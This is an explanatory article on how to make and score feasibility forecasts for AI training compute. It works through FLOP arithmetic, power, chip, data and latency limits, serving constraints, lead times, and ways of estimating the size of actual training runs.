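# How to Score Technical Feasibility Forecasts about AI Training Compute

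## What is a feasibility forecast, and how does it differ from a prediction of what will be built?

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large number of internal values, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so people who want to know what AI might be like in 2028 or 2030 often start by asking how large a training run (the computation that produces one model) could be by then.

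A feasibility forecast is a claim about what could be trained or built by a date if someone chose to do it. A practice forecast is a claim about what will be trained or built. The two are easy to confuse because they can share a date, a unit and even a number. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training runs of 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) will likely be feasible by 2030, but adds that whether anyone attempts one depends on a willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

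### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

One way to get the total for a model is to work from the model itself. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, sets out the sum. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore about

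C = 6 × N × D.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those a given token passes through.

The other way is to work from the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take less work to process. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP at either precision, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets up to twice the FLOP from the same hardware. No large run reaches these peak speeds, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. It is typically 30% to 50%, and 40% is a common assumption.

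Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, makes a convenient example. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, at 16-bit precision:

16,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6.2e6 seconds ≈ 4e25 FLOP.

The model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the six-times rule gives 3.6e25 FLOP. The agreement is good because Meta published the details. The estimate can be poor when a developer publishes little. For example, Epoch AI places its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in a class with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction.

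Developers use many kinds of chip, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents, each representing about 2e15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

### Could and will

Let F be the feasible maximum, the largest training run that some developer could carry out by a given date under stated assumptions. Let A be the largest actual run, the largest that anyone did carry out by that date. Then

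A ≤ F.

This is nearly a tautology, since nobody can do what isn't feasible. But the whole problem of checking feasibility forecasts comes from it, because an actual run gives a lower bound on F but no upper bound.

The largest feasible training run can be much larger than any that developers have carried out. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. GPT-4 used around 2e25 FLOP, so the site could do a single run of about 1.4e27 FLOP in that time if all its chips can work on one job. The largest run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 5e26 FLOP. The chips could also be used for 70 smaller runs or many experiments, and Lee's calculation doesn't predict which use Microsoft will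 choose.

Developers also choose when to train. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model from November to January. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had forced it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. A practice forecast of a November start would have been wrong, but the delay wouldn't count against a forecast that Anthropic could start in November.

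People separated the two questions before modern AI. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who used the name "exploratory engineering" for the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed a century earlier what rockets could do, a result that did not depend on who would build them. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, recommends treating most ideas about the future of AI the same way.

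Feasibility forecasts about compute are partly predictions of what will be built, because they are tied to dates. The computing power available in 2030 will depend on which chips and power stations people decide to build before then, so any forecast of what could be built by 2030 must assume some of what will be built. Epoch AI, for example, based its estimate of how fast data-centre power in the United States could grow on projections of how fast it would grow, and called the result arguably conservative for that reason.

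### Capacity and design

Some feasibility forecasts are capacity claims, about the size of a training run. Others are design claims, about what model a given amount of compute could produce and serve to users.

Vladimir_Nesov has made both kinds of claim. The capacity claim is about OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. This is easy to check using Vladimir_Nesov's rule of thumb that one H100 yields about 1e21 FLOP a month at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast, so the site would yield 1e27 FLOP a month or a little more and reach 4e27 in three to four months.

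The design claim is that flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters could be in service around the end of 2026. The argument depends on memory. At 8-bit precision a parameter takes one byte, so a model with 30 trillion parameters needs 30 terabytes. Vladimir_Nesov argues that to serve it cheaply, a developer wants to fit the whole model in one group of tightly linked chips. Nvidia's Blackwell racks hold 14 to 20 terabytes, while the smallest pod of Google's Ironwood chips holds 50, and Google and Anthropic were to have Ironwood in bulk in 2026. A reply in the same thread disputed the need for a single group. The Chinese company DeepSeek served its V3 model from units of 320 chips spread over 40 separate machines, which suggests that engineering can get around the limit.

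That objection does not affect the Abilene figure, which is the practical reason to keep the two kinds of claim apart. A run of 4e27 FLOP could train very different models, so a forecaster can be right about the capacity and wrong about the design. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Epoch AI assumes, the run could train a model with about 5.8 trillion active parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, the model would have 2.6 trillion active parameters, or about 21 trillion in total if it uses an eighth of its parameters at a time.

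### Four readings of "feasible"

Even for capacity claims, people use the word "feasible" in at least four ways. A run may be feasible in the sense that:

- physics and engineering allow it;
- the supply of chips and power allows it;
- one company could do it with its usual share of that supply;
- it would be worth paying for.

Suppose someone forecasts that a training run of 1e29 FLOP will be feasible in 2029. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a six-month run of this size needs about 8 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that in 2029 the world has 40 million H100-equivalents with power to run them, and the largest AI developer controls 4 million of them.

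As a claim about physics and engineering, it is true by a wide margin. The relevant limit is delay. Each training step has to wait for signals to pass between chips, and beyond some point adding chips no longer shortens the wait. Epoch AI put this "latency wall" at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 30 times the compute of the imaginary run. As a claim about supply, it is also true, since 8 million chips is a fifth of the world's stock.

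For a single company with its usual share, the claim is false because the largest developer has half the chips it needs. Reading a forecast this way can lower it considerably. In Epoch AI's central estimate for 2030, AI data centres in the United States have about 30 gigawatts of power, and the best-supplied company can use about 8 gigawatts for one training run. The usual share also changes over time. Epoch AI assumed 10% to 40% in its 2030 forecast, and later estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with its total growing faster than the world's.

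The developer in the example could still succeed by running its 4 million chips for a year, which is physically possible. But Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, partly because better algorithms arrive while an old run is still going. The year-long run is therefore possible but probably not worth paying for. Whether the one-line claim was right depends on a word the forecaster never defined and a duration they never gave.

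The choice of reading also affects the inequality, because A ≤ F holds only while the assumptions behind F are true. If a company buys twice its usual share of chips, or spends more than the model will ever earn, its training run can exceed a maximum calculated from usual shares or sensible budgets. Exceeding that maximum shows that one of the assumptions failed.

### Who relies on these forecasts

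People who plan for the risks of advanced AI use compute to judge how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive. Vladimir_Nesov expects the growth of pretraining compute to slow about threefold in 2027–2029, because the training systems on the current path would cost around $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If so, the yearly chance of crossing some transformative threshold will fall after the slowdown. A planner who takes "4e27 FLOP is feasible in 2026" to mean that such a model will exist in 2026 will expect dangerous capabilities too early. The opposite mistake is to treat the labs' largest runs as the limit of what is feasible, which leaves a planner unprepared if a company or government trains a larger model.

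 In plain terms, mistaking "could" for "will" brings false alarms, and mistaking "did" for "could" brings surprises.

Regulators use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists this among its advantages. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets that threshold or they expect it to. Erben and colleagues recommend using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires a practice forecast. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will cross a threshold therefore start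 from investment in the largest run and the number of models developers train each year. If a regulator instead set the threshold at a tenth of what the Abilene site could do, it would be 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, at about 5e26, would barely cross it, and most of the models the regulator meant to cover would fall below it.

Investors size markets from projected compute. Activant Capital's *Sizing the market for AI compute* (2026), for example, forecasts an AI cloud market of about $450 billion. Revenue comes from chips that customers pay to use, so an investor who treats feasible capacity as demand counts sales that nobody has agreed to. Others have made the opposite mistake, taking the absence of much larger models as a sign that scaling had ended. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, who objected that people were declaring pretraining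 over before the big new data centres had been given time to produce results.

Pandey's objection points to a problem with all such claims, which is that the absence of a training run neither proves nor refutes them. Suppose nobody has trained a model with 4e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The claim that the Abilene site could do it may still be right, because OpenAI may have divided the chips among smaller jobs, or it may be wrong, because the chips may have come late or failed too often when running together. The list of completed runs would be the same in either case. A completed run of 4e27 FLOP would have proved the claim, and a run of 1e28 would have refuted any forecast that put the maximum at 4e27. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade probability forecasts, need an outcome to compare with the forecast, and nobody ever observes the feasible maximum.

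## How is a feasibility forecast about training compute made?

Nobody observes the largest training run or model that is feasible, so forecasters have to calculate it. They start from quantities they can measure or project, such as power supplies, chip production and the memory in the machines that run finished models.

For example, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made the capacity claim that training runs of 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. Vladimir_Nesov made a design claim in a 2026 post that estimated the largest models developers could train and serve in each year from 2023 to 2031.

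### Four limits on a training run

When Sevilla and colleagues wrote, training compute was growing about fourfold a year and the largest runs used about 5e25 FLOP. Six more years at that pace would lead to about 2e29 FLOP. They examined whether electric power, chip production, training data or the latency wall might prevent this. For each one, they estimated the supply in 2030 and converted it into the largest run it would support. The ranges are 80% intervals.

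| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, distributed network | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | not a supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

A distributed network trains one model in several data centres at once, which lets a developer draw electricity from more than one region. The data centres have to exchange updates after every batch of data, so the links between them could also limit the size of a training run. The paper found that likely bandwidths would support training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, and that adding more fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

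The bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and the advanced packaging that joins the two. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its central case, one developer could train a model on about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

The range for data is very wide, partly because the compute that a dataset can support rises with the square of its size. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and the formula C = 6ND becomes

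C = 0.3 × D².

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of about 7.5e28 FLOP. Images and video add to the supply, but it's hard to say how many text tokens a second of video is worth. One guess is between 2 and 290.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is open to dispute. In an earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir_Nesov suggests that a mixture-of-experts model with 1 in 32 of its parameters active might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the same dataset supports only a twelfth of the compute, and a run of 4e27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, though repeating the data a few times would help.

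Latency sets a limit because some steps in training can't happen at the same time. A model finishes one batch of data before it starts the next, and within each batch the layers run in order. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

T = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches.

With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6e31 FLOP. This estimate counts only delays inside a single server. Delays between servers lower it to about 7e30 FLOP, still far above the limits set by power and chips.

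### The power calculation

Sevilla and colleagues thought power would limit training compute before anything else did. They first calculated how much power a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need.

The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B needed about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 27 MW in total. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Meta's, but the authors expected it to need much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

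- Chips were becoming 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, or about 4 times by 2030.
- Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the operations per watt.
- Runs were getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last about 3 times as long as Meta's 72 days, or 216 days.

Together these make a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The power needed is then

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW,

which the authors round to 6 GW.

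They then estimated how much power one developer could get. Data centres in the United States had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow to about 90 GW in 2030 at 15% a year. Ordinary uses such as web services and cloud storage would take up about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company would have 33% of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. This is more than the 6 GW the run needs, so the run is feasible in the central case.

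A single 5 GW campus could also reach 2e29 FLOP, but only if it trained for more than 300 days. In 100 days, it would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

### Combining the limits

A training run needs power, chips and data all at once, so the scarcest of them sets the maximum. In simplified form, the model is

F = min(power, chips, data, latency).

The power limit is calculated in two steps. A distributed run is limited by either electricity or bandwidth, whichever allows less compute. The developer can choose between a distributed run and a single campus, so the power limit is set by whichever allows more.

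Because none of these inputs is known exactly, Sevilla and colleagues made a low, a middle and a high guess for each one and treated them as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They then fitted a metalog distribution to each set of guesses. A metalog is a flexible curve that can pass through any reasonable set of three such points. They drew a value for every input, calculated the largest feasible run, and repeated this many times to get a distribution. The central result was about 2e29 FLOP.

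The draws are linked with a Gaussian copula, a method that makes inputs tend to rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. For example, the model uses a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because a world that invests heavily in chips will probably invest heavily in power too.

Correlation between the constraints matters because the model takes the minimum of the limits they set. Suppose there is a 50% chance that power will allow a run of some size and a 50% chance that chips will. If the two limits are independent, the chance that both will allow it is 25%. If they have a rank correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 34%. A forecaster who ignored this correlation would underestimate the chance that large runs are feasible.

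Two of the listed correlations seem to have the wrong sign. Run length has a correlation of +0.5 each with growth in power and growth in chip production, on the grounds that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce. But scarcity means slow growth, so that reasoning implies a negative correlation. As listed, the model tends to pair long runs with plentiful power, which widens the final range at both ends. With negative correlations, longer runs would partly make up for scarce power, and the range would be narrower.

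### Where behaviour enters

Several inputs to this "technical" estimate are really predictions about what companies will do.

The 33% figure was a best guess at Google's share of the world's AI chips in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about half of its capacity went to its cloud business. Google DeepMind, which trains the company's largest models, probably used a little under half of Google's compute, or about 12% of the world total. Google could take chips back from its cloud customers for one enormous run. Whether that counts as feasible depends on whether the forecaster means anything Google could do or only what it could do without damaging the rest of its business.

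The 80% share for training is circular because it assumes the fourfold annual growth whose feasibility the forecast was meant to establish. The reasoning is that a company will use about as much compute to run last year's models as it used to train them. If training compute has since grown fourfold, training gets four units for every one used to run models, or 80% of the total. If training compute only doubled each year, the same reasoning would give 67%. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to run models, which would leave 56% for training and experiments together. The final training run gets only part of that. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the final run made up a small share of research spending at all three companies it covered.

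Run length is also a choice. The economic limit of about nine months comes from supposing that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A longer run gets more use out of the chips, but the developer has to start sooner, with older algorithms and hardware. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of length L is worth an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year for the same price. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027.

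The 216 days in the power calculation are within this limit, but later work suggests that runs may not get that long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, mentions reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months. In a forecast of power demand, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. They estimate that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, but they don't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

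If runs stay at 72 days, the factor of 24 drops to 8, and a run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 17 GW instead of 6. A developer with 8 GW could then reach only about 9e28 FLOP.

The last behavioural input is the growth rate of data-centre power. It is based on projections from utilities and analysts, which were mostly between 10% and 17% a year, although planned construction in 2024 and 2025 implied 32%. The result is very sensitive to this rate because the power available for AI is what remains after other uses are subtracted from the total, so a small percentage change in the total causes a much larger one in the remainder. At 20% growth, the total in 2030 would be 119 GW rather than 90 GW, and the power left for AI would double.

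The table below repeats the central calculation with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Power for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 GW | 2.7e29 |
| Run lasts 72 days instead of 216 | 8 GW | 9e28 |
| Largest share is 12% instead of 33% | 2.9 GW | 1e29 |
| Training gets 56% instead of 80% | 5.5 GW | 1.8e29 |
| Data-centre power grows 10% a year instead of 15% | 2.9 GW | 1e29 |
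| Data-centre power grows 20% a year instead of 15% | 16 GW | 5e29 |

Each of these changes is plausible, and four of the five lower the answer to below 2e29. None involves a new fact about physics or engineering.

Other changes would raise the estimate. If TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, devoted all of its leading production lines to them, the authors estimated that chip supply would allow a largest run of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. A developer could also pay for its own power stations. The authors estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplied, which a company already buying the chips might accept. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten. Because of obstacles like this, the authors assumed that power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and analysts were forecasting.

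The figure of 2e29 is an estimate of what one company could do if utilities, chipmakers and its rivals all behave roughly as expected. It would probably be a good deal higher if the United States made a single training run a national priority.

### From training compute to a model that people can use

Vladimir_Nesov's design claim starts in a similar way. The leading AI companies each had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nesov assumes that about 300 MW of this went to pretraining one model for 2026, which is enough for 200,000 H100s. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation the run comes to

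200,000 chips × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

The next step is to find the compute-optimal model, meaning the one that performs best for that amount of training. Nesov assumes a mixture of experts with eight times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token. Published experiments suggest that such a model should train on about 120 tokens per active parameter. For N active parameters,

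6 × N × 120N = 1.3e27,

which gives N ≈ 1.3 trillion. The whole model therefore has about 10 trillion parameters and trains on about 160 trillion tokens.

A developer also has to serve the model to users, which sets a separate limit on its size. Each time a model produces text, the chips have to read its parameters from memory. If the model is too large for one machine, the developer can split it into stages on several machines, and the work passes through them in turn. Adding machines makes room for a larger model but slows each pass.

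Nesov requires 80 tokens a second and assumes that each pass produces three tokens, with a technique that predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them. A pass can then take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. Half of each machine's memory holds parameters, and the other half intermediate results from users' conversations.

Let R be the time a machine takes to read its entire memory. With n machines, reading the parameters takes n × R/2. Reading the conversation data takes R/2 in total, however many machines there are, because each machine reads only a fraction 1/n of its store on any one pass. The requirement is therefore

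(n + 1) × R/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds.

A server with eight H100s has R = 20 milliseconds, so n can be at most 2. Two of these servers together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and half of that is available for parameters. At 4-bit precision, each byte stores two parameters, so the largest model they can serve has about 1.3 trillion parameters.

The table applies the same steps to other years, using the machines that were or will be widely available.

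| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal size (parameters) | Serving limit (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2e26 | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6e26 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

On this account, developers in 2024 could train a compute-optimal model but could not serve it at an acceptable speed and cost. A model with 4.2 trillion parameters would need seven H100 servers. Each pass would take 80 milliseconds, and users would get about 37 tokens a second, less than half the target. Developers therefore had good reason to train a smaller model. The limit rose about twentyfold when Nvidia began to sell its 14-terabyte Blackwell racks.

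Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 was probably a model of the 2025 scale, but OpenAI released it before the new racks were available. On the best servers likely to be available in quantity at the time, a model of that size would have produced at most 44 tokens a second.

The serving limit depends on behaviour as much as the power estimate does. The target of 80 tokens a second is a judgement about what users will tolerate, not a physical limit. If the target were 40, a developer could use four servers with H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. These would hold about 4.5 trillion parameters, just enough for the compute-optimal model of 2024, so the forecast would change from "not feasible" to "feasible". Spreading a model over many machines, as DeepSeek does, is another way around the limit, though Nesov doubts that it will work well for the largest models.

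Nesov expects training compute to limit model size again from 2028. The model for that year has 30 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, and ideally it would train on 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, which is too few by a factor of 4.5. Nesov splits this factor evenly, so the developer repeats the data 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be.

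Nesov also projects training runs further ahead, and for 2030 expects a run of 1e29 FLOP that uses 7 GW for three months. Epoch AI's central estimate, by Sevilla and colleagues, was 8 GW, which would give 1.1e29 FLOP in three months. The two forecasts are almost identical but rest on very different assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that one company would have about 10 GW and put 80% of it into a single run, while Nesov assumes that a company will have 28 GW and use 25%. If Nesov is right about the supply, a company willing to use 80% could do a run of about 3e29 FLOP in the same three months. Nesov's figure for 2030 is therefore closer to a practice forecast, and the corresponding feasible maximum is about three times as high.

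### Lead times

The main challenge to such extrapolations came from within Epoch AI. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that compute growth will slow because each expansion takes longer to plan and build than the one before. They estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a new model and deploying it.

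Larger projects take longer because they involve slower steps. A lab that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one, or a power station to supply it, takes two to three. If a lab wanted $300 billion of compute, someone would probably have to build a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

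Lead times matter more if investors fund expansion in stages. Edelman and Ho think investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are too uncertain. They expect investors to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next. Each round has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

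This argument is a stronger reason to lower a practice forecast than a feasibility forecast. Construction times limit what anyone can do by a given date, since even a developer with unlimited money would have to wait four to five years for a new chip factory. But waiting to see the returns is a choice. An investor who was sure of the outcome could pay for the factory, the power station and the data centre at the same time, and the total delay would be about as long as the slowest of them takes to build.

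The size of the effect is also uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years. Edelman and Ho's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but elsewhere they discuss eight months, or even four. Spending has also grown faster since they wrote, by about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

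Edelman and Ho also note that their conclusion applies most directly to a lab's whole stock of compute, only part of which goes to any single training run. A lab can keep making its runs larger for a while by giving them a larger share of the stock. They thought this might let training compute keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years, even if the stock grew more slowly.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, came out in the same year and was more optimistic. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will take about 1e29 FLOP to train if current trends continue, and that the largest runs will need about 10 GW. It finds that the problems with data, chips, power and latency all look surmountable, and names investment as the largest uncertainty. Its projection extrapolates what developers have been doing, while the earlier forecast of 2e29 FLOP estimated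 what they could do, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Epoch AI had reduced its estimate of the feasible maximum.

The report also gives a rough idea of how long runs can keep growing faster than the supply of chips. It estimates that one of the largest runs uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is under way, and that capacity grows about 2.3-fold a year while training compute grows four- to fivefold. If run lengths stay the same, the share that one run needs roughly doubles each year. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, it would reach 26%, the share that Sevilla and colleagues allowed, around the beginning of 2029. After that, a run could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips, unless one developer gained an even larger share.

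## How much less compute do labs use than they could, and why?

Measuring how much less compute labs use than they could requires knowing the size of their actual training runs, which developers rarely publish. Most of the figures in use are outside estimates. A few are accurate to within a factor of three, but others could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

### How outsiders size a training run

Sometimes the developer reports the training compute itself. Inflection AI reported 1e25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2, and Epoch AI entered that figure in its database. If a developer publishes only the parameters and training tokens, the six-times rule (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a figure that is nearly as reliable. If it publishes neither, but reporters or satellite images reveal which chips were used, how many and for how long, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by their speed,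 utilisation and training time. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

When none of these details are public, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

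To test this, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose actual figure was 1.0e24. The method does not work for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, because some of their performance comes from compute used after training. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, only a judgement that they probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP.

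| Method | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed total | Inflection-2 | 1.0e25 | Within 3x |
| Parameters and tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | Within 3x if both are public |
| Chips and time | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Within 3x if public, 31x if guessed |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 2.2x on average, up to 5x |
| Stated cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | About 3x |

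Two methods can give very different estimates of the same model's training compute. An estimate based on benchmark scores gives 6.4e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But in a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that is 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, so even the low end is about twice the benchmark-based estimate.

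The hardware estimate is probably closer to the true figure. GPT-4.5 disappointed people for its size, and the benchmark method always underestimates compute for a model that scores poorly for the amount it used. The method assumes a fixed relationship between compute and scores, so its estimates also can't be used to judge whether larger runs are still worthwhile. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

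### What belongs in the count

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to count. In the simplest case, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit precision can nearly double a run's FLOP without making the model twice as well trained.

In reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. This stage uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because they spend much of their time generating attempts. In its study of two Chinese companies, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and at most 20% for reinforcement learning. A month of reinforcement learning on a given cluster may therefore add far fewer FLOP than a month of pretraining, though it costs the same.

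A model can also benefit from compute used to train other models. A large model can write training text for a smaller one, or a developer can train the smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. The answer could change which model counts as having used more compute. If a lab uses 3e26 FLOP to train a large model and then 1e26 to train a smaller one that learns from it, the smaller model's total is 1e26 FLOP if the large model's compute is excluded and 4e26 if it is included.

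Finally, labs train models that they never release, or release many months later. Epoch AI finds large models by going through company announcements, leaderboards and popular downloads. In mid-2025, this turned up 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP and 22 more that might have been. A model that stays inside the company won't appear in any of these places. The largest known run is therefore only a lower bound on the largest actual run:

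largest known run ≤ A ≤ F.

Any measured gap between the first and the last of these is partly a gap in public knowledge.

### The largest known run

In September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. If that estimate belongs in the most reliable class, its 90% interval runs from 1.7e26 to 1.5e27 FLOP.

By September 2026, the record for the largest known training run had hardly risen in a year and a half. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6e26 FLOP. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have grown about 13-fold between then and September 2026. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, because developers also stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

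The most likely candidate for a larger run is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic has not published a figure, but outsiders guess that the run used close to 1e27 FLOP, based on the same arithmetic as Nesov's 1.3e27 for a 2026 model. These guesses may well be right, but they aren't independent evidence of how much of its capacity Anthropic uses, because they are based on an assumption about that share.

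### Measuring the gap

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI since it became part of SpaceX. If every chip worked on one training run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 8-bit precision, the total would be

1.5 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 9e27 FLOP.

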